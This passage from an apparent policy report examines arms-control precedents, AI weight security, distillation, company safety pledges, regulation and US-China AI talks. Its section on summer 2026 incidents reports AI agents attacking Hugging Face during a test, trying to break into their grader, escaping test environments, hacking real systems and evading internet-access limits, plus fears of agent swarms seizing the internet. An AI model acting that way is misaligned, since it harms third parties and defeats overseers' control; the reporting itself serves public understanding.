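Even after Pasechnik's defection, the United States and Britain pressed Gorbachev only in private, partly because they wanted his reforms to succeed. Their experts visited several Soviet sites in 1991. Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in 1992, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories to Western inspectors. By 1992 the violation had lasted about 17 years, and nobody had imposed a serious penalty for it.

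This case gives some support to Scher's preference for whistleblowers over technical monitoring, because a defector revealed far more than satellites had. But he came forward 14 years after the convention took effect, and violations of an AI agreement might need to be detected within months.

### Comparing the cases

The table lists the conditions under which governments tried to limit each weapon. It includes the missile gap as a case where governments had no agreement to keep.

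| | Value of the weapon | Visibility | Parties | Timing | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | Very high | Large plants visible, bombs easy to hide | Two that mattered | Only the leader had the weapon | Punishment without a veto | No agreement |
| Missile gap (1957–61) | High | Low until satellites | Two | Deployment just starting | None | Both sides built more |
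| SALT I (1972) | High, but each side had plenty | Launchers visible, warheads hidden | Two | After mass deployment | Satellites, threat to resume building | Launchers frozen, warheads multiplied |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Doubtful | High | Two | Before large deployment | Satellites, threat to build more missiles | Lasted until the US left in 2002 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Moderate | Low without inspectors | Two | After deployment | Inspections, threat to redeploy | Missiles destroyed; US left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
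| START and New START (1991–2026) | High, but each side had plenty | Good with inspectors | Mainly two | After mass deployment | Inspections, threat to resume building | Deep cuts, then expiry |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Low to the US, high to the Soviet Union | Very low | Now over 180 | After the US programme ended, before the largest Soviet expansion | Complaints subject to a veto | Secret violation for about 17 years |

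Almost all of these seven cases involve the same two rivals, so they are not independent tests. They fit Vaynman and Volpe's argument fairly well, because the agreements that worked the longest covered weapons the other side could count. No outside authority enforced any of the agreements.

Many arms control agreements also followed a frightening crisis. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders and agreed with Britain to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or more. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that such strong fears persuaded countries to accept unusually intrusive inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

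The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's mandatory inspections applied only to countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union did not accept each other's inspectors until 25 years after the Cuban missile crisis. They left underground tests out of the 1963 test ban because they could not agree on how many inspections would be needed to verify a ban on them. The United States wanted seven a year, and Khrushchev had offered two or three.

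Fear of nuclear weapons did not produce an arms control agreement in 1946, less than a year after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities. The Berlin crisis of 1961 led to no agreement either, and the Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests during it. Crises were so common in the Cold War that almost any treaty would have followed one within a few years, so the timing of a treaty is weak evidence that a crisis caused it. President Nixon thought biological weapons were useless, and that was enough to produce the Biological Weapons Convention without a crisis.

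The other common explanation for arms control is near-equality between rivals. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American government that tried to lock in its nuclear advantage in the 1940s and 1950s, then turned to arms control after the gap had closed and new weapons had made both sides less secure. SALT I and START fit this pattern, but the 1963 test ban does not, because the United States was still far ahead. In 2026 the United States and Russia let their last arms control treaty expire, even though they had almost the same number of deployed warheads and Russia had made nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine. Neither parity nor fear is sufficient for an agreement, and at least one agreement was reached without either.

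Parity may have helped mainly because extra nuclear weapons eventually stop mattering. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the strategic value of these weapons levels off once a country can be sure of retaliating after an attack. A country with 1,000 warheads that would survive a first strike gains little from another 100, so it can accept its rival having a few more. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI capability would similarly stop being useful. Two equally matched AI powers might therefore find a freeze fair and still each want to get ahead.

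## Why security requirements pose a different problem from safety requirements

Spending an extra month testing a model gives a developer's rivals a month to catch up, while protecting the model from theft makes catching up harder. Companies and governments therefore have a selfish reason to want security even if nobody else adopts it. But they still invest less in it than the public needs, and governments have little desire for their rivals to invest in it at all.

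### Who bears the cost of a theft

Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, puts the cost of running one at less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief who copies the weights pays only to run the model and can also remove its safeguards against misuse.

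Suppose a theft would cost the developer $10 billion in lost sales, and its country and the wider public another $40 billion. A security upgrade that cuts the chance of theft by ten percentage points is worth $1 billion to the developer and $5 billion to everyone together. The developer will buy the upgrade at $500 million but not at $2 billion, although the total benefit exceeds either price.

Some losses fall entirely on others, not on the developer. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives the example of a foreign government that plants a hidden flaw in a model to exploit in wartime. The flaw would not reduce the developer's profits in peacetime.

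Much of what firms give up for security is speed. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters story from November 2026, reports that OpenAI kept most of its code in one place, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects. Some employees who complained concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, and one source said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

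A common rule for all the companies in one country would stop any of them from gaining by skimping. It would also fix a second problem, that a foreign spy needs to steal from only one of them. Suppose three American developers have equally good models and each has a 30% chance of losing its weights to China in a given year. If the thefts are independent, China has a 66% chance of getting at least one model. If one developer cuts its own risk to 5%, that chance falls only to 53%, but if all three do, it falls to 14%. The first upgrade removes 12 percentage points of risk and the third removes 23, so a developer that worries mainly about Chinese competition has more reason to pay for security once the others have.

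### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to which attackers each should stop. The table's cost for full-scale SL5 sites is Nevo's estimate.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures | Cost or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard cloud protections, a second login step | Small |
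| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Encrypted weights, guarded data centres, outside reviews | Thorough use of ordinary industry practice |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software | Tighter limits on what staff can do |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave | Much less convenient work, perhaps redesigned data centres |
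| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connections, eight independent layers of defence | Years of development, tens of billions of dollars for full-scale sites |

The top two security levels differ in how high a priority stealing the model is for a state. RAND thinks the leading states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares a top-priority operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

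Limiting how fast data can leave a building makes model weights slow to steal because the files are so large. Copying a two-terabyte model takes about 27 minutes at ten gigabits per second but 185 days at one megabit per second, by which time a rival six months behind would have built its own. Thiergart and colleagues warn that the same limit may prevent companies from training one model across several sites.

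Research secrets are much harder to protect, because a useful idea may fit into a few lines of code. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. Governments usually respond by telling each employee only what the job requires. In her talk *Security* (2025), Lisa Thiergart argued that the extreme version of this practice would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

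RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The task force behind the draft standard wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Developers would have to start on the buildings and chips years earlier, and nobody can be sure the measures would work. Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best ones.

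### Where developers stood in 2026

Developers do not publish their security levels. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with some well below that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had promised to protect their weights from crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others had made no public security promises. Anthropic's promise covered state-sponsored hackers only when they used broad, untargeted methods, according to passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The company expected to need a higher standard later.

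Several incidents in 2026 suggest that research secrets, at least, had less than SL3 protection. In July, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to get into OpenAI employees' accounts and reached the company's main code repository. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. The same month, the startup Cathedral Systems said it had hacked Anthropic and reached internal channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the exposed data included business contacts and basic user records. In November, OpenAI announced that it would bring in Cathedral to test OpenAI's defences.

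None of these intruders is known to have taken model weights, and OpenAI said that its main code store does not contain them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025. Models from Meta and Mistral did leak in 2023 and 2024, but through outsiders the companies had given copies to. The lack of known thefts is only mildly reassuring, because many security officials told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of major state attacks.

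### What each government wants

A government gains from securing its own developers whatever its rival does, so it can start without a treaty. A treaty would also secure the rival's developers, which the government's own spies would not want. State hacking is extensive. RAND cites reports that American agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, and that the head of the FBI implied China had more than 175,000 hackers. During the Washington naval talks, the United States read Japan's cables, an advantage it would have lost if Japan had used better codes.

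A shared security standard hurts the follower more than the leader because the follower has more to gain from stealing the other's models. The imbalance is even larger for China because most Chinese companies release their best models for anyone to download, as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes. If both countries adopted SL5, the United States would protect its most valuable models, while China would protect models it was about to release anyway. China could reasonably see such a treaty as a way to preserve the American lead.

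Governments are more likely to agree on a lower standard. SL3 is meant to stop criminals, terrorists and disgruntled employees but not a determined intelligence agency, so two governments could both require it and still spy on each other. Each would benefit if terrorists couldn't get the other's models. The United States set a precedent in 1991, when it began a programme to help guard and dismantle former Soviet nuclear weapons, partly because it feared someone would steal them.

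The risk of sabotage gives both sides a further reason to want security. Thiergart expects the incentive to sabotage a rival's models to rise steeply once AI does much of the research, because a developer that lost even a few weeks at that point might never catch up. If neither side could sabotage the other, neither would have to worry about falling behind this way. But each government would still prefer to be the only one with that protection.

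### A lead that a rival can steal

Suppose a leader finishes a model six months, roughly the American lead over China, before its follower could build an equal one. If the weights are secure, the follower has to build its own model. Otherwise, it steals the weights after one month and then develops the model as fast as the leader would. The table shows where the leader ends up if it pauses for safety work before developing its model further.

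| Length of the pause | Secure weights | Weights stolen after one month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months ahead | 1 month ahead |
| 1 month | 5 months ahead | Level |
| 4 months | 2 months ahead | 3 months behind |
| 6 months | Level | 5 months behind |

If its weights are secure, the leader can spend four months on safety and still be ahead. If the follower can steal the weights, it will take the lead if the leader pauses for more than a month. The last column exaggerates how far ahead a Chinese thief would get, because the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. Still, few leaders would pause for four months if they expected their weights to be stolen after one month.

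The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a similar result. When losing the race is as bad as a disaster and everyone knows the size of the lead, the leader's safety level equals its lead. A theft that cut the lead from 0.3 to 0.05 would therefore lower the leader's safety level from 30% to 5%.

Security has the opposite effect on rivals that are still level, because it raises the value of coming first. Suppose each month as the only owner of the best model is worth $5 billion. Coming first with a six-month lead is then worth $30 billion if the weights are secure, but only $5 billion if the loser can steal them after a month. Suppose also that skipping a safety test would raise a company's chance of coming first from 50% to 60% and add $1 billion to the harm it can expect to suffer. The company would skip the test if the weights were secure, because the better odds would be worth $3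 billion, but would run it if the loser could steal them, because the same odds would be worth only $500 million.

Better security should therefore help most when one side already has a clear lead, as the United States has over China. American companies' best models are closer in capability, so better security could make the race among them more reckless unless a common rule also covers safety.

A secure leader may also choose not to pause. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Someone who thinks this way might use a secure lead to get further ahead.

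### Secrecy and inspection

The measures that keep spies out also keep inspectors out. An SL5 site has no outside connections, and only a few closely vetted people can enter its most sensitive areas. A government could use the same measures to hide a forbidden project. A defector would be less likely to expose it, as one exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, because fewer people would know enough about it.

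Strong security could also help inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that strong security may offer the only chance to monitor how a country uses its AI models. If a model's weights exist in only a few data centres, inspectors can watch those instead of every large computer. They would have to check for themselves that insiders could not smuggle the weights out. Governments that want this option would benefit from planning for inspectors before they build the data centres, which are hard to alter later.

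### Copying without theft

Securing a model's weights does not preserve a developer's lead if the developer releases them publicly. RAND points out that once a model is public, guarding particular copies of its weights no longer has any value. Security can then protect only the developer's head start before release and the research secrets that cannot be learned from the weights.

Selling access to a model also lets rivals copy some of its abilities by training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, have done this since at least late 2024, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The three American agencies describe millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok,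 many of them through resellers that hid customers' locations, and conclude that distillation made Chinese AI development significantly faster and cheaper.

The general claim is plausible, but the dates in the agencies' account are inconsistent with the models' release dates. The account lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and both American models came out after the middle of that year, so they could have helped only with later versions.

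The US and Chinese governments are already in dispute over this kind of copying. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

Developers can make distillation harder by protecting a model's hidden reasoning, the steps it works through before answering, which is especially useful for training another model. In an internal test described in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, attackers recovered this reasoning in 54% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but in only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Attackers could still train on the answers that every customer sees. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists cruder defences,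 such as quietly giving suspected copiers a weaker model, which would also cheat honest customers suspected by mistake.

A developer can completely prevent distillation only by withholding its model, which means giving up sales. But a rival cannot start distilling a model until it is released. If a safety requirement delays release by 30 days for testing, a rival that depends on distillation must also wait 30 days, unless it can steal the weights first.

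## What AI companies and their regulators have agreed to

A developer that holds a model back for safety work loses sales, so a promise to do so is a good test of whether developers will restrain themselves when they face competition. Anthropic published the first such promise in September 2023. It withdrew the central part in February 2026 but delayed its next model anyway nine months later.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

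Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was a set of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to put stricter safeguards in place before going further. If the safeguards were not ready, the original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

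Anthropic hoped that rivals would copy the policy and that governments would act once a model crossed one of the policy's thresholds. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, according to Anthropic (2026), and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that followed. Anthropic also built better safeguards because of the policy, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, which it turned on for its strongest models in May 2025.

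Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce the policy, and it had an escape clause. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, Anthropic could also loosen them if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, dated 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic said it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available before such studies ended. The company added that the US government had become more interested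 in competitiveness than in safety, and that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone.

Anthropic also feared that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund write that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

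Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter on LessWrong replied that Anthropic's employees had never described the policy that way. Karnofsky is right about the text, but Williams and Freund observe that many people took the promise as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

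The change matters even if the old promise was always conditional. Suppose two developers are each willing to use a costly safeguard if the other does. Both will keep it if they start with it and drop it only when the other does, but neither will adopt it if they start without it and wait for the other. Anthropic has moved from the first approach towards the second. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to try to match any rival's better ones if the cost is similar, though it says it will also adopt stronger safeguards if it has a clear lead.

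In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments. It met one goal early. By October 2026 it had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The goal was for the system to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such weaknesses. But Anthropic chooses the goals and judges its own progress, and it must get outside review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances.

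Anthropic gave up the promise before reaching the levels at which keeping it might have become very expensive. This is therefore good evidence that a company can expect competition to make restraint unaffordable, but it does not show how long Anthropic would have kept to a pause once it had begun.

### Incidents and pauses in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to break into the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies also escaped their test environments that summer, and that some hacked into real systems.

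OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, Axios reported, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. On 20 September an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI has also tested safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, so it has not abandoned this line of models. Anthropic also had incidents, and in August it stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks.

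These pauses were probably expensive, but each company was responding to a danger that its own systems had just exposed. A developer whose agents attack strangers can expect lawsuits, investigations and worried customers, so it has a selfish reason to stop until it has fixed the problem. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that a company would slow down for everyone's benefit, though they show that a leading developer can stop important work for weeks when it thinks the alternative is worse.

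### "We Must Pace the Frontier" and the Accord

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that he thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By 2026, he argued, an extra year or two of research on existing models could greatly reduce the danger. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

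His essay links to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The signatories urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI. They did not promise to slow any project themselves, and most of them could not have done so.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

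Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised to bring in evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he also said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Hassabis also expressed support.

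OpenAI had therefore matched the one step that does not limit speed. Evaluators are still useful because someone would need to check compliance with a pacing agreement. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors act for a government that can punish the bank. Evaluators from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, can report what they see but cannot order a company to stop. Musk's version of restraint could make pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh find that rivals have more reason to cheat when they can hide their best models for longer.

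Trump rejected a slowdown, but on 29 September he announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. The six companies committed to four layers of safety controls and audits. According to Gan, the Accord sets no penalties and does not address the speed of development, so he expects it to do little to slow the race. NDTV Profit quotes Trump calling the agreement "morally binding".

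The Accord has one advantage over Anthropic's 2023 policy because the main American rivals signed it together. If one of them skimps on its audits, the others can cite the text they all signed.

### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, in the second part of his essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its filters against misuse. (Johnson describes the six weeks as a delay to the release, but both Mathur and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* say that they apply to the start of training.)

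The company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. It had also brought in evaluators from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Amodei said the company could extend the delay if its progress was unsatisfactory by January.

Six weeks is a substantial delay when, by Amodei's estimate, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. In Gan's model, a developer that delays alone for six weeks loses about 4% of what it stands to gain. Yet *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, jumped on news of the delay. Investors may have thought that the delay would cost little, or that it would prevent a more expensive accident. One day's trading is not enough to tell which, but it suggests that restraint does not always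 lower a company's share price.

Anthropic's pause is the closest any company came in 2026 to slowing down for the common good. The company also acted out of self-interest, since it is using the pause partly to protect its weights and research secrets from theft. Johnson reports that Anthropic also meant the pause to push other companies to call for a larger halt, and that Amodei suggested Anthropic would not stand by while competitors passed it.

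Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones. If each generation takes four months, this adds about 12% to the time between generations. If AI research speeds up until a generation takes two weeks, the same wait halves the pace. The rule therefore slows a company little now and would slow it most during an intelligence explosion, when it would also be most tempted to drop the rule.

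In 2026, the measures that several rivals accepted together left their speed alone, while those that slowed a developer bound only that developer.

| | Does it limit speed? | Who can enforce it? | Did rivals match it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy before 2026 | Only if safeguards fell behind | Anthropic | 11 companies adopted similar policies |
| OpenAI's pauses (August and September) | Yes, temporarily | OpenAI | Anthropic paused some work after its own incidents |
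| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | No | Nobody | Not a company promise |
| Amodei's promise of evaluators (September) | No | Nobody, though evaluators can report violations | OpenAI made the same promise |
| White House Accord (September) | No | Nobody | Six companies signed |
| Anthropic's delay (November) | Yes, by about six weeks | Anthropic | Not when Amodei announced it |

### The argument that regulation helps China

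A government can impose the same rule on all of its companies, and Amodei now wants a law that lets a regulator block the training or use of a model until its safeguards are ready. He prefers this to limiting how much compute companies use for AI research, because such a law would reward companies for finding safer methods.

The main objection is that such a law would let China win the AI race. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Its supporters treat every month gained in AI development as worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". A month later, OpenAI wrote to the American government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined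 to overtake us by 2030".

Abiri rejects the three assumptions that the Regulation Sacrifice depends on: that a lead lasts, that regulation slows companies down, and that going faster makes the country safer.

On whether a lead lasts, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But a small gap in test scores can still take months to close, and Amodei puts the Chinese lag at 6 to 12 months. Someone who expects a decisive breakthrough before rivals catch up may think even a short lead is worth protecting.

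Abiri addresses whether regulation slows companies by citing research on environmental rules, which has generally found small effects on competitiveness and some useful innovation. This research is reasonable evidence about AI rules on reporting and security, but much weaker evidence about a rule meant to slow development, because such a rule is intended to cause delay.

His third criticism is the strongest. A country that races without safeguards may give many people the means to make biological weapons, or deploy systems it cannot control, and a lead over China would not protect it from either. The incidents of July 2026 support him, because American models attacked an American company during American tests, and Chinese progress played no part. A domestic safety rule could have prevented some of the harm even if China had not adopted one.

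Abiri's argument is a stronger case for testing, security and control of existing systems than for a long slowdown by one country. A country that slows down alone gives up part of its lead and remains exposed to dangerous models built abroad. China also regulates its own companies. Since 2023 it has required them to register many public chatbots and have them assessed before release, though largely to control political content.

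### Laws in the United States and Europe

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The ban's supporters said that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

California had passed its law, SB 53, that September. It requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own plan. By the end of 2025, Anthropic was earning $10 billion a year, or more than $1 million an hour. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Neither law limits how fast companies can develop AI.

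A law that punishes companies for breaking their own plans gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic meets the requirements of such laws with a separate compliance document, and its more ambitious goals remain voluntary.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can fine those that fail to do so up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or order a model off the European market. Most leading developers have agreed to follow a code of practice that explains how to comply. Unlike the Act, the code is not binding, and the London think tank Chatham House considers it vulnerable to political pressure for that reason.

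France and Germany had lobbied to weaken the Act's rules for such models during negotiations. In July 2026, the EU postponed the Act's separate rules on "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. Those rules cover uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices, so the postponement is better evidence of the EU's growing concern for competitiveness than of a retreat on frontier safety.

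Governments also lack the means to check what companies tell them. Regulators struggle to hire experts and often have to rely on the developers' own tests. Chatham House puts the money set aside for enforcing the AI Act at €1 billion, and reports that the digital industry spent $175 million lobbying in Brussels in 2025.

As a result, companies still largely decide how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to this on democratic grounds. They cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought that experts should measure a risk and that society should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years would be about 1% a year for each person, or 100 times that limit. (Amodei's estimate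 of 10% or more has no such deadline and may include lesser disasters.)

The politics of AI in the United States may be changing. Johnson describes a broad backlash against AI in the midterm elections of November 2026, which the Democrats won. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority. But Trump can veto a bill, and Congress can override him only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

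### Competition law

Without a new law permitting it, companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might violate the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A deal between leading developers to release fewer models, or to release them later, resembles a cartel's agreement to limit output.

Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an American engineering society that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court replied that Congress had already chosen competition, and that anyone who thought competition dangerous should ask Congress to change the law.

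Regulators have good reason to be suspicious when competitors agree on standards. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies that agreed on a common safety standard could likewise agree not to exceed it, so that none of them had to spend more than the others.

The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing incident reports or developing common tests carries much less risk than agreeing on release dates. This may be one reason companies have accepted evaluators and audits more readily than limits on speed, though the commercial reason is probably more important. Companies can also lobby together for a law, and obeying it would not make them a cartel. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor some voluntary agreements that give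 the participating companies a defence against antitrust claims.

The Indian Express quotes Amodei as saying that companies should work together on voluntary standards in the meantime, because passing laws takes time. Companies could do this for testing and security, but they would need the government's help to pace AI development, and the current government has refused to slow down.

### Rules that protect incumbents

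Some critics suspect that leading companies want regulation to keep out new competitors, a form of regulatory capture. If a safety law cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. A limit on the pace of development could protect incumbents even more by making them harder to overtake.

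Amodei published his first essay two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, which encouraged such suspicions. Alberto notes that some readers dismissed it as marketing. However, Anthropic has proposed thresholds meant to limit the rules to developers whose models could pose catastrophic risks, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Those developers would have to hire at least one independent evaluator and report serious security incidents within 15 days. A rating and assignment system would stop them from picking the most lenient evaluator.

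Thresholds protect small companies, but a start-up that wants to compete at the frontier must eventually cross them and bear the full cost of compliance with less revenue than its rivals. Governments could reduce this disadvantage by paying for the tests or charging fees in proportion to revenue.

A rule that serves incumbents' interests can still make AI safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a race among fewer firms is less dangerous, so keeping out a new competitor could lower the risk of catastrophe even as it raises prices. The public would then be paying incumbents higher prices in return for safety, and could reasonably demand that the rules slow the incumbents down too.

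## What the United States and China have agreed to

A law that slows only American companies gives Chinese ones time to catch up. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing on a common rule. By early December 2026 they had agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, but they had announced no limits on how fast either country develops AI.

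### Declarations and early talks

In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories resolved to study the risks together and to develop their own policies, "collaborating as appropriate", which left each free to decide how much to do. The next day the United States and several allies, but not China, agreed with leading companies that governments should test new models before release.

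The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closer to setting limits. The United States, 26 other countries and the EU promised to work on thresholds above which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer reduced them. China attended but did not sign.

In Paris in February 2025, China and about 60 other countries and organisations signed a statement calling for open, inclusive and safe AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The American refusal showed that the new government disliked international rules, but it did little harm to safety, because the statement set no limits and contained less about catastrophic risk than the Bletchley Declaration. A year later, the United States and China endorsed a voluntary declaration in New Delhi.

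Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the Americans wanted to manage specific risks, while China saw the talks more as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done.

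In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, but neither offered a way to verify compliance. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, written before the talks of September 2026, calls it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It probably required no concession from either country, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. The Geneva talks between the two countries on AI lapsed after Trump took office.

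### The dialogue and the incident channel

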